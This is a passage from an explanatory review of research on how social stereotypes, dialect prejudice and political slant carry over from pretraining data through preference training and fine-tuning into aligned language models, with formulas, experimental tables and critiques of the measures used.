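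The reward models had different developers, training data and sizes, so the researchers checked whether the same difference existed before reward-model training. They found it in the probabilities that the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to the words, and in the pretrained versions of both models.

They also used the formula for the optimum in reverse. Any two language models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ define an implicit reward, which is the reward that preference training would need in order to turn the first into the second:

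$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

Here $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. (Readers who consult the paper should know that Christian and colleagues write $\beta$ the other way up in the formula for the optimum. There it multiplies the reward, and the penalty's coefficient is $1/\beta$, so a large value means a weak penalty.)

The raw ratio gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would produce, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two models' probabilities. With Gemma 2 2B as the first model and Llama 3.2 3B as the second, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 tokens, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama chat models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size.

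This traces the difference to the pretrained models but not to particular documents. Google and Meta have not released the two corpora, and the model families also differ in architecture and tokenization.

#### How much preference data it takes

In the most direct test, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using identical data and settings. In one set of runs, with about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 training steps. It stabilized about a third of the way through training, without closing.

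In another set of experiments, they varied the amount of data from about 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, drawn from a larger collection. More data helped, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference between the Gemma and Llama models. The source of the data had little effect.

A reward model built on a third model family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, leaned toward communion even more than the Gemma one, and its gap with the others did not close at the largest amount of data. Two reward models from another team still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs, but that team had used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

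These runs are good evidence that ordinary preference data leave inherited values partly in place, but weaker evidence that those values are hard to remove. None of the datasets was designed to balance agency and communion, and few people writing chatbot comparisons have reason to rank love against freedom. The researchers also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Training all the parameters might narrow the gap further.

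#### When both channels push the same way

The two channels can add up. Suppose that the reward includes a term $\alpha\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, so that answers earn more simply because the starting model already finds them likely. If two answers are otherwise equally good, the optimal odds are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

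Odds of 9 to 1 become 27 to 1 if $\alpha$ is half of $\beta$, and 81 to 1 if the two are equal. Preference training can therefore amplify the skew even if no one prefers men as engineers.

A reward model could acquire such a term from the language model it was built on, but human raters can also supply it. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that annotators systematically favor familiar text, and that this "typicality bias" plays a central role in the loss of variety after alignment. In a related example from Casper and colleagues, the reward model will learn to reward confidence itself if the base model's confident answers also tend to be correct.

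### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) study what happens when training continues after alignment. They call a model elastic if it tends to return to its pretrained behavior under further fine-tuning. They distinguish resistance, the tendency of pretrained models to keep their original behavior, from rebound, the tendency of models to return to that behavior faster the further alignment has moved them from it.

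Their explanation rests on the size of the datasets. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, so they treat training as compressing several datasets together with limited capacity. When a small amount of new data disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

$$|\mathcal{D}_i|\cdot\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,\mathcal{D}_i) \approx \text{the same for every dataset } i$$

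Ji and colleagues compare this to springs in series, where the same force stretches a soft spring more than a stiff one. If the pretraining corpus is a thousand times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data deteriorates a thousand times as much as the fit to the corpus. The result depends on assumptions about how probability is spread over the possible answers, which they name as the main theoretical limitation. The theory also assumes that models learn the datasets together, but real models learn them one after another.

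The test for resistance used three successive checkpoints from a fine-tuning run. The researchers trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. The second, backward direction gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons across three Llama models and three datasets. Some differences were substantial, such as 0.159 against 0.202, and others were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Loss is an imperfect measure of difficulty because it includes the entropy of the target text. If the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable answers, training backward would give a lower loss even without any resistance.

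To test for rebound, the researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favorable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models with more positive training started out better but fell faster, then leveled off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in versions of TinyLlama, a small model, that had been pretrained on more text. The TinyLlama result is the best evidence that pretraining itself matters.

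#### Later tests

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, confirmed the rebound in newer models but found that it works in both directions, not only toward harmful behavior. Models first fine-tuned to behave badly returned to normal within a few steps of benign training. A model may therefore regain a bias it was trained out of just as easily as it loses one it was trained into.

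They also found that narrow training data make alignment less durable. They taught models to answer safely with four datasets, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safe behavior faster, even when later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Similarly, if a developer tried to remove a stereotype with a few thousand formulaic examples, it might return sooner after further training than if the examples had been more varied.

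A third result shows that fine-tuning can also have lasting effects, which a simple pull toward pretraining does not explain. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models in one direction, reversed the change until the models scored about the same as before, and then repeated the original fine-tuning. The longer the first round had been, the faster the models relearned, so the first round had left changes in the models that the scores did not measure.

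Pretraining can have a similar lasting effect. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) pretrained models on different schedules of aligned and misaligned text, then fine-tuned them all on the same aligned examples. Afterward, their free-form answers looked equally good. But on prompts designed to elicit misaligned text, models from a balanced schedule gave that text a higher probability than models from an imbalanced one.

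All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and most measured safety or sentiment. Applying their results to social bias or RLHF is reasonable but still a guess. Rebound happens only when someone trains the model again, so it matters most for open models, which many people fine-tune for their own purposes.

### What a reward aimed at the bias can do

The optimum formula also implies that bias need not be permanent, because any answer with a probability above zero in the starting model can reach any odds if its reward is high enough. Bhatia and colleagues confirmed that suitable data had been missing. When they built a synthetic preference dataset whose preferred and rejected answers differed clearly in values, preference training did change the models' stances, though in ways that depended on the algorithm.

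GX-Chen and colleagues go further and deliberately cancel the prior. Among the answers that score above a threshold, their method picks the one that the starting model finds most likely. It then gives every other good answer the same reward as that one, plus a bonus of $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times less likely the answer is. In the engineer example, "she" receives a bonus of $\beta\ln 9$, and the two pronouns are equally likely at the optimum. The method improved quality and variety in language models and in models that generate chemical structures. GX-Chen and colleagues did not design it for social bias, but it shows that a KL penalty need not preserve the starting model's skew.

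The right correction depends on the prompt. Suppose a model gives "he" odds of 9 to 1 for engineers and 1 to 9 for nurses, and a developer adds a uniform bonus of $\beta\ln 9$ for "she". The odds become even for engineers but fall to 1 to 81 for nurses. The odds for engineers are still 81 times those for nurses, so the stereotype is intact even though the overall share of women has risen. Olmo 3's stories about workers showed a similar pattern. To remove the stereotype, the developer would have to know about the skew and set a different reward for each occupation.

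Reinforcement learning is also limited to rewarding answers that the model produces. If the starting model gives a certain kind of answer once in a million attempts, that kind of answer will almost never appear during training, however high its reward. Supervised fine-tuning can get around this because people or other models supply examples of such answers.

### Small penalties and no penalty

Developers often set $\beta$ very low. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value. At that setting, if two answers began with the same probability, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. The prior then hardly matters wherever the reward distinguishes between answers. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a much stronger penalty, with $\beta$ at 0.04, delayed the collapse of training on mathematical problems but kept the model too close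 to its starting point and lowered its accuracy. Developers who care mainly about such tasks therefore have a reason to choose a weak penalty.

Some developers drop the KL penalty altogether. Ettinger and colleagues removed it from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, describing this as common practice, and found that training remained stable. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point, which suggests that the penalty was never the only thing limiting how far models move.

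If "he" and "she" earn the same reward, any $\beta$ above zero preserves their original odds at the optimum. With no penalty ($\beta = 0$), odds of 9 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 9 are equally good under the objective, and the outcome depends on the path training takes.

Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used it without a KL penalty to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. The model improved at these tasks while its scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar results on the new tasks but lowered the unrelated scores more. They argue that reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already gives, so among many equally good solutions it tends to find one close to the original model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise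 attributes the effect to training on the model's own answers rather than to the KL term.

The way preference training works suggests that bias survives it too. Many current algorithms reward an answer according to how it compares with other answers to the same prompt. If all the answers earn the same reward, the comparison is zero and does not push the model in any direction. Neither study measured social bias, though, and preserved test scores do not guarantee that stereotypes are also preserved.

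Training without a KL penalty can also make a skew worse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety to reward maximization, and a KL penalty counteracts that loss without removing its cause. When a model settles on one of several equally good answers, it is more likely to settle on one that started with a 90 percent probability.

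### When training misses the optimum

The formula describes the best possible model under the objective, and real training may stop well short of it. A developer who stops training early will usually leave more of the starting model in place than the formula predicts. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view does not explain some regularities in real runs, such as reward rising roughly with the square root of the divergence from the starting model.

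The model may also be unable to reach the optimum, because no setting of its parameters produces exactly those probabilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a small $\beta$ then favors models that concentrate on a few valid answers over models that stay close to the base model's variety. In that case the 9-to-1 odds would change even with equal rewards, and they could easily become more lopsided.

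Finally, the formula treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Training it to be polite about one group may change what it writes about another, and a correction learned from direct questions may not carry over to stories. For prompts unlike those used in preference training, the odds can move in either direction, so researchers have to measure them before and after training.

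## Social stereotypes from the corpus to the aligned model

Yahia and colleagues tracked social stereotypes through training by testing more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers save as it trains. They mainly used StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of sentence pairs in which one sentence fits a stereotype and the other goes against it. Some pairs differ in the trait, such as "lazy" and "diligent" in a sentence about Italy, and others differ in the group, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people.

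The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length. At 50 percent, the model prefers the stereotyped sentence as often as the other one.

### Bias appears early in pretraining

The smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, acquired nearly all of its measured bias within the first 7 percent of pretraining. These are its scores on the 1,677 pairs of CrowS-Pairs:

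| Point in training | Bias score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% |
| Step 10,000 (0.5% of pretraining) | 54.9% |
| Step 40,000 (2%) | 58.4% |
| Step 130,000 (7%) | 58.1% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% |
| End of mid-training | 59.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.1% |
| Final Instruct model | 59.7% |

Almost two thirds of the rise during pretraining had happened by step 10,000. Each score has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, so the small changes after step 40,000 mean little.

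The first row of the table shows a weakness of the test. A model with random parameters has learned no stereotypes, yet it scored 46 percent overall and only 21 percent on the pairs about religion. Features of the sentences unrelated to stereotypes, such as which words they contain, must therefore affect the score. This makes the change in a score during training more informative than its level. By the end of pretraining, the religion score had doubled to 43 percent, which taken alone would suggest a slight tilt against stereotypes because it is below 50 percent.

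Sentence probabilities are also only an indirect measure of what users see. Yahia and colleagues tried a third test, BBQ, in which the model answers multiple-choice questions about people. Early checkpoints often gave no valid answer, and the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters favored particular answer letters even after post-training. BBQ spreads the stereotyped answers about evenly over the letters, so a model that keeps choosing "A" gets a bias score near zero whatever it has learned. The evidence that bias persists in these small models comes mostly from the probabilities they assign to sentences.

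### Word associations in the corpus

Yahia and colleagues suggest that a stereotype is a pattern of co-occurring words like any other, so a model picks it up while learning to write fluently. Over pretraining, the bias score rose with the model's ability to predict the last word of a passage (correlation 0.90). This is weak evidence for their explanation, because any two quantities that rise early and then level off will correlate.

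A better test is whether the model's strongest stereotypes are also the strongest in its corpus. Raw counts would be misleading here, since common words appear near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), the association score defined earlier, corrects for this. Written with counts, it is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(u,v) = \log_2\frac{c(u,v)\,M}{c(u)\,c(v)}$$

Here $c(u)$ and $c(v)$ are the counts of the two words, $c(u,v)$ is the number of times $u$ appears with $v$ within 40 words of it, and $M$ is the number of words in the corpus. (In practice, Yahia and colleagues add 1 to each count to avoid zeros.)

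Take an invented corpus of 1 billion words in which "Italy" appears 100,000 times:

| Word | Total count | Count near "Italy" | PMI with "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| lazy | 20,000 | 400 | log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 |
| diligent | 5,000 | 50 | log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 |

"Lazy" appears near "Italy" eight times as often as "diligent" does. But it is four times as common in the corpus, so its association with Italy is only twice as strong. The two PMI values therefore differ by 1, since each unit represents a doubling in strength. Both values are high mainly because a window of 80 words includes many chance pairings. These inflate both values equally, so subtracting one value from the other removes the inflation.

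Yahia and colleagues correlated this difference with the model's preference for each sentence pair, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation appeared early in pretraining and stayed fairly stable afterwards, including through post-training. It was positive for most types of bias in OLMo 2 and Pythia, an older family of models trained on a different corpus. Post-training therefore left the pattern of stereotypes largely unchanged, and the stronger ones still matched the stronger associations in the corpus.

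### Different data, similar profiles

If the corpus causes the bias, changing the corpus should change the bias. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that each had 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, but used different data recipes. Some recipes used different web corpora, some left out a source such as code or Reddit, and others filtered the same corpus more or less strictly.

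The models' overall scores were fairly similar, from 52.0 to 59.8 percent on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4 to 63.7 percent on StereoSet. Their scores also varied by category in similar ways. On average, they were highest on disability (75 percent) and lowest on sexual orientation (43 percent) and religion (44 percent).

Some of the variation between recipes may be chance. The scores of the ten small Pythia models that differed only in random seed (which sets the starting parameters and data order) had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet. Across the 25 recipes, the standard deviations were 1.8 and 1.1, only about 40 percent higher. A developer could not simply pick the least biased seed, because the seed closest to 50 percent on one test was not the closest on the other.

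These results make it doubtful that replacing one general web corpus with another will remove much bias. The bias could still come from the corpus, because most of the recipes draw on the English-language web and so probably contain many of the same associations. Part of the common profile also comes from the test itself, since the untrained OLMo model already scored lowest on religion and sexual orientation.

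The recipe with the lowest CrowS-Pairs score, 52.0 percent, kept only the 3 percent of a web corpus that a classifier rated most educational. The unfiltered corpus scored 59.2 percent. On StereoSet, the same filter lowered the score by 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

### Activation patching

A model could get similar scores before and after post-training but produce them differently. To check for this, Yahia and colleagues used activation patching, the test of internal activity described earlier. They added noise to the word that names the group, restored the original activity at one word and one layer, and measured how much of the stereotyped preference came back.

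For gender in the OLMo 2 model, noise reduced the average preference from 0.241 to 0.145, measured as a difference in log-probability per token. Restoring the activity at the group word in the first layer reversed 70 percent of the drop, bringing the preference back to about 0.21.

StereoSet may count an ordinary preference for certain words as social bias. When the group word was scrambled, 60 percent of the preference for the stereotyped word remained. Some of that may reflect information that got through the noise, but the model may also find the stereotyped word more likely regardless of the group. Across the three model families with post-trained versions, scrambling the group word removed between 40 and 85 percent of the base model's preference.

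The researchers also swapped activity between the base and post-trained models, in both directions. At the group word in the first layer, the other model's activity restored about the same share of the preference as the model's own activity did. The shares differed by at most 0.024, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The two models' representations of the group are evidently interchangeable for this purpose.

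This is good evidence that post-training did not rebuild the internal basis of the bias, but the models had changed very little overall. The weights of the base and post-trained versions had a median cosine similarity of at least 0.987, where 1 means the same direction, so a large change in the early representation of a word like "Italy" would have been surprising. Heavier post-training, such as the long reinforcement learning runs behind recent reasoning models, might have a larger effect.

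The comparison also depends on finding the right base model. The weights of the released OLMo 2 1B base model had almost no similarity to those of the Instruct model, so Yahia and colleagues used a late mid-training checkpoint whose weights did match. Anyone comparing the two released models would have attributed differences between separate training runs to post-training.

### Post-training can strengthen a stereotype

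Some individual preferences shifted even though the overall scores barely changed. The table shows the change in average preference for the stereotyped sentence between the base and post-trained models, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Gender | Race | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +8.1% [+1.3, +15.6] | −2.6% [−14.0, +7.4] | +14.1% [+3.1, +26.8] |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +2.2% [−0.6, +5.0] | −4.0% [−9.1, +0.4] | +9.7% [+5.6, +14.4] |
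| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.4% [−7.9, +7.1] | −1.8% [−13.6, +11.3] | −8.9% [−19.6, +2.1] |

Yahia and colleagues describe these changes as modest and mixed in direction. Three of the increases have intervals that exclude zero, but every decrease, including the 8.9 percent fall for profession in Llama 3.2, could be due to chance. The clearest result is that ordinary post-training strengthened occupational stereotypes in two of the three models.

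Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Their evidence does not fully support this, because the post-training they studied was mostly aimed at other goals. Rewards that distinguished between biased and unbiased answers might reduce bias much more.

### Gender and occupation in generated text

Tests that let a model write freely are closer to ordinary use, and they show larger changes. Thaler and colleagues compared OLMo 7B with Dolma, its training corpus of about three trillion tokens. For each of 220 occupations, they took 100,000 documents and counted words such as "she" and "father" in sentences that mentioned the occupation. They then prompted the base model and two post-trained versions with requests about each occupation or openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber". This produced more than 3 million texts, and they kept those with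 words for only one gender.

The base model mostly followed the corpus and exaggerated its gender imbalance. Women's share of its texts was on average 8.5 percentage points below their share in Dolma. After supervised fine-tuning, women's share was 10.5 points above the Dolma share, and in the Instruct model, 27.1 points above. The prompts and the sampling method explained less than 3 percent of the variation within each model.

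The averages conceal large differences between kinds of work:

| Sector | Base model | After SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |

*Women's share of generated texts minus their share in Dolma, in percentage points.*

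Scientists and engineers went from mostly men in the corpus to mostly women in the aligned model, while construction workers and mechanics remained mostly men. The gap in women's share between life science and construction grew by about 42 points. By this measure, post-training widened the gender gap between manual and professional work, although it reversed the overall tilt against women.

Thaler and colleagues looked for an explanation in the post-training data. By their count, the fine-tuning set was 61 percent male, which is more balanced than Dolma but cannot by itself explain why the model over-represents women. In the preference data, the average imbalance was 12.8 percent in the preferred answers and 20.4 percent in the rejected ones, so preference training may have unintentionally rewarded balance. Still, the results do not fit a simple account in which the model copies the frequencies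 in its fine-tuning data. Installation and repair jobs leaned slightly female in that data, yet they were the sector in which the fine-tuned model fell furthest below Dolma.

Gadhia and colleagues found that even the base model of the newer Olmo 3 assumed a higher share of women than US labor statistics show for nearly all of 84 occupations. This could be because the base model had already trained on a good deal of chatbot text during mid-training, but the corpora and prompts also differ. Whatever the cause, the overall gender tilt of one base model does not reliably predict that of its successor.

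Gadhia and colleagues also found a bias that can't be detected by counting the men and women in the stories. When the prompt stated the worker's gender, stories about men were more varied in content than the base model's after every post-training stage, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. Stories about women were only 0.27 standard deviations more varied after supervised fine-tuning, and were not significantly more varied than the base model's after the later stages. The base and post-trained models received different prompt formats, but this is unlikely to explain the gap because the prompts for men and women were otherwise the same.

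### Transgender and nonbinary people

Most bias tests cover only men and women. Ovalle, Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, reviewed the documentation of 15 leading chatbots and found five public benchmarks of social bias that the developers had used. All five covered men and women, but only two included any transgender or nonbinary identities.

For their own test, they gave models 90,000 openings such as "Alex came out as genderfluid and" and collected five continuations of each. A classifier labeled each continuation's portrayal of the person as positive, negative or neutral. The table gives the percentage of negative portrayals for transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people minus the percentage for people with binary identities.

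| Model | Base | SFT only | DPO only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

Applying DPO directly to the base model clearly reduced the gap in both Pythia models. It made almost no difference in the smaller Llama and more than doubled the gap in the larger one. The usual sequence, with supervised fine-tuning before DPO, widened the gap in three of the four models and left it unchanged in the fourth.

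After the full sequence, all four models had gaps between 13 and 16 points, although their base models had ranged from 4 to 15. This convergence suggests that the shared post-training data largely set the final level, since the models should have stayed further apart if the bias were mainly inherited. Ovalle and colleagues instead present their results as evidence that aligned models keep and amplify the biases of their base models.

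The three preference datasets contain possible causes. Ovalle and colleagues searched them for terms such as "transgender" and found about 1,300 examples, most of them from Reddit, including debates about transgender athletes. One dataset also used insults and other harmful content in examples meant to teach refusal. DPO contrasts a preferred answer with a rejected one, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the same data uses only the preferred answers. The researchers suggest that a model trained this way may learn to repeat the harmful content, though they did not test this by changing the data.

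They also measured how much DPO changed the probabilities of stigmatizing sentences in 15,600 pairs, with one sentence in each pair about a gender-diverse group and the other about a binary group. DPO favored the sentence about the gender-diverse group in 51 to 92 percent of pairs, depending on the model. These shifts correlated only weakly with the starting model's preferences (−0.37 to +0.21), which again suggests something other than simple inheritance. However, DPO may have made the names of some groups more likely in any sentence, which this measure would count as stigma.

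The classifier has a similar problem, since it may rate a story about discrimination as a negative portrayal even when the story is sympathetic to the person who suffers it. In one example, a continuation about a bigender person changed from describing a slow but important transition to describing a fear of being fired, and the estimated probability of a negative portrayal rose from 5 percent to over 90 percent. Still, a model that keeps turning neutral openings into stories of hardship does treat these groups differently, and hardship was one of the most common themes when portrayals became more negative.

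### Dialect prejudice

None of these tests covers the way people write, which also reveals their background. A model that has learned to be careful when a prompt mentions race may still respond to dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They used matched-guise probing, adapted from sociolinguistics studies in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers.

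Hofmann and colleagues gave models short texts in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and in standard American English. Each text went into a prompt that asked what the writer was like. In one setting the standard version was a translation with the same meaning, and in the other the texts were unrelated. For a trait $t$ such as "intelligent", the association score in the setting with translations is

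$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p(t\mid a_i)}{p(t\mid s_i)}$$

where $a_i$ is a prompt with an African American English text and $s_i$ is the same prompt with the standard version. A score of zero means that dialect makes no difference on average. A score of 0.69 means that the trait is typically twice as likely after African American English.

They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The same three were among the top five stereotypes of African Americans in surveys of American students from 1933 and 1951. The models' associations with the dialect were more negative, as measured by crowd-sourced ratings of the adjectives, than the stereotypes in any of the surveys, the latest from 2012. When the prompts named African Americans directly, the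 associations were much more favorable. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models in the study trained on human feedback, gave only positive traits in direct tests and only negative ones in dialect tests.

The prejudice also affected simulated decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and in a hypothetical murder trial they chose the death penalty more often for defendants who used the dialect. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against nonstandard writing cannot fully explain the results.

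Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides racism but leaves it intact. Their comparison cannot isolate the effect of feedback, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-2 in size, data and many other ways. They also call the covert stereotypes a fundamentally different kind of bias from the overt ones, which fits the possibility raised earlier that feedback reduced the overt bias but missed the covert one. In either case, a developer who tested only direct questions would wrongly conclude that the model was fair.

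#### A controlled test with Llama 3

Barnhart and colleagues did the preference training of Llama 3 8B themselves, so they could isolate the effect of that training, and they found that it hardly changed the model's dialect associations. Besides DPO, they used ORPO, which learns from preference pairs without a reference model, and RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Training for three epochs instead of one also made little difference, as did using two other preference datasets.

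The researchers found a different bias in Llama 3 than in the older models. Llama 3 associated both very unfavorable and very favorable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with standard English. Its direct associations with African Americans were unfavorable, unlike those of GPT-4, although the researchers warn that the direct scores are unreliable because they rest on a small number of terms for racial groups. The combination of favorable direct associations and prejudiced indirect ones therefore does not occur in every model. When the texts in the two dialects differed in meaning, Llama 3 did show the older pattern for jobs, linking less prestigious occupations to African American English.

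Supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the associations harder to change. In the setting with translations, DPO alone raised the average trait score by 0.175, which means that the likelihood of a trait after African American English, relative to standard English, rose by about 19 percent. With fine-tuning first, the score rose by 0.053, or about 5 percent. These figures show how easily the associations change but not whether they improve, because an equal rise for every trait would not make a model more or less prejudiced.

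Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, which had far more post-training, came closest to treating favorable and unfavorable traits alike. But it associated nearly all the traits more with standard English than with African American English. Barnhart and colleagues interpret this as a new bias replacing the old one. The result at least shows that more extensive post-training can alter covert associations that their shorter runs did not change. Those runs trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited their effect.

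#### Newer models

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six models, including Microsoft's Phi-4, Google's Gemma 3 and DeepSeek R1, assign a higher probability to a next sentence in the same dialect as the passage before it. All six assigned a higher probability to the standard English sentence, even when the passage was in African American English.

The models differed when they had to choose between the two continuations. After a passage in African American English, Phi-4 chose the standard version 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek R1 was close to even, and Gemma 3 chose African American English 63 percent of the time. Gemma's choices contradicted the probabilities it assigned, so tests of sentence probability may not predict what a model does when asked to choose. A preference for standard English is also different from a negative stereotype of people who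 do not use it. The preference could reflect the larger amount of standard English in the corpus.

These three models came out between December 2024 and March 2025 and are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Bhargava and colleagues had models, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, choose between equally qualified candidates. The models tended to favor the marginalized candidate once the order of the names no longer mattered. Anthropic and OpenAI have not released the base versions of those two models, so outside researchers cannot tell whether post-training reversed an earlier bias, as it did for women in OLMo 7B, or whether the base models already favored marginalized candidates.

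## Political slant and state media in training text

Measuring the politics of a corpus means judging whole documents, because a political opinion usually takes at least a sentence to express and people on opposite sides of a dispute often use the same words. A stereotype, by contrast, can appear simply as words that tend to occur near each other. Researchers now use language models for most of the work of judging documents, and these models make errors of their own.

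Ceron and colleagues took this approach with the training data of Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. They picked model families whose pretraining corpora do not overlap, so that shared documents could not explain any similarities between the models.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning documents

The researchers randomly sampled 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, and 200,000 from each of the other datasets except Olmo 3's preference data, which they processed in full. They left out code, mathematics and non-English text.

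Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labeled a document neutral, the other model's label was used. If one labeled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, Gemma's label was used. The instructions defined left and right in American terms, giving "death tax" as an example of right-leaning language and "estate tax" as its left-leaning counterpart.

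| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 [1.73, 1.82] |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 mid-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 [1.59, 1.73] |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 [2.17, 2.38] |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 [2.45, 2.66] |
| SFT data | Olmo 3 supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 [5.75, 6.90] |
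| DPO data | Olmo 3 preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 [4.17, 4.80] |

*Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.*

At least 93 percent of each dataset was neutral, mostly because it had nothing to do with politics. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a much wider margin in the post-training data. Left-leaning documents commonly discussed minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones commonly discussed taxation, Christianity and gun laws.

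The classifiers missed many left-leaning documents. In a test on 2,923 American news articles labeled by people, the classifiers found 59 percent of the left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones. About four in five of their left and right labels were correct. On 145 political documents from Dolma, they found 81 percent of the left-leaning documents and 89 percent of the right-leaning ones. If the classifiers made the same errors on the full samples as on the news articles, the true ratios would be about a third higher than those in the table.

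But the corpora contain far more neutral text than the news test did. If the classifiers mislabeled just 2 percent of the neutral documents in Dolma 3 as left or right, about a third of the documents with those labels would be neutral. The confidence intervals cover only sampling error, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Ceron and colleagues also checked the imbalance by source. They used human ratings of articles to classify 94 of the most visited American news outlets as left- or right-leaning, and counted the politically slanted documents from each group. Left-leaning outlets supplied 85 percent of these documents in Dolma 3 and 86 percent in RefinedWeb. This confirms the imbalance less strongly than it seems to, because 74 of the 94 outlets (79 percent) were left-leaning. The imbalance may therefore come largely from the makeup of American online news and not from anything the developers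 did.

### Comparing stances in the data and the models

To compare data with models, Ceron and colleagues needed a measure that worked for both. They used eight policy issues, such as expanding the welfare state or restricting migration. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy, and the score for a dataset was

$$S_{\text{data}} = \frac{\text{supporting} - \text{opposing}}{\text{supporting} + \text{opposing}}$$

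In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, for a score of 0.59. 234 documents supported restricting migration and 280 opposed it, for a score of −0.09.

The classifier's labels were correct an average of 78 percent of the time on 200 documents that people had labeled, and it found 84 percent of the documents with a given label. Human annotators also disagreed with each other, and the agreement between two annotators ranged from 0.48 on budget restraint to 0.89 on the environment, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

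The models answered 239 statements from online voter guides in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare on at least three days a week. Each statement came in six wordings, including a negation and a reversal, and with 12 different instructions. The researchers sampled 30 answers to every combination, or 2,160 per statement. A model's stance on policy $p$ was

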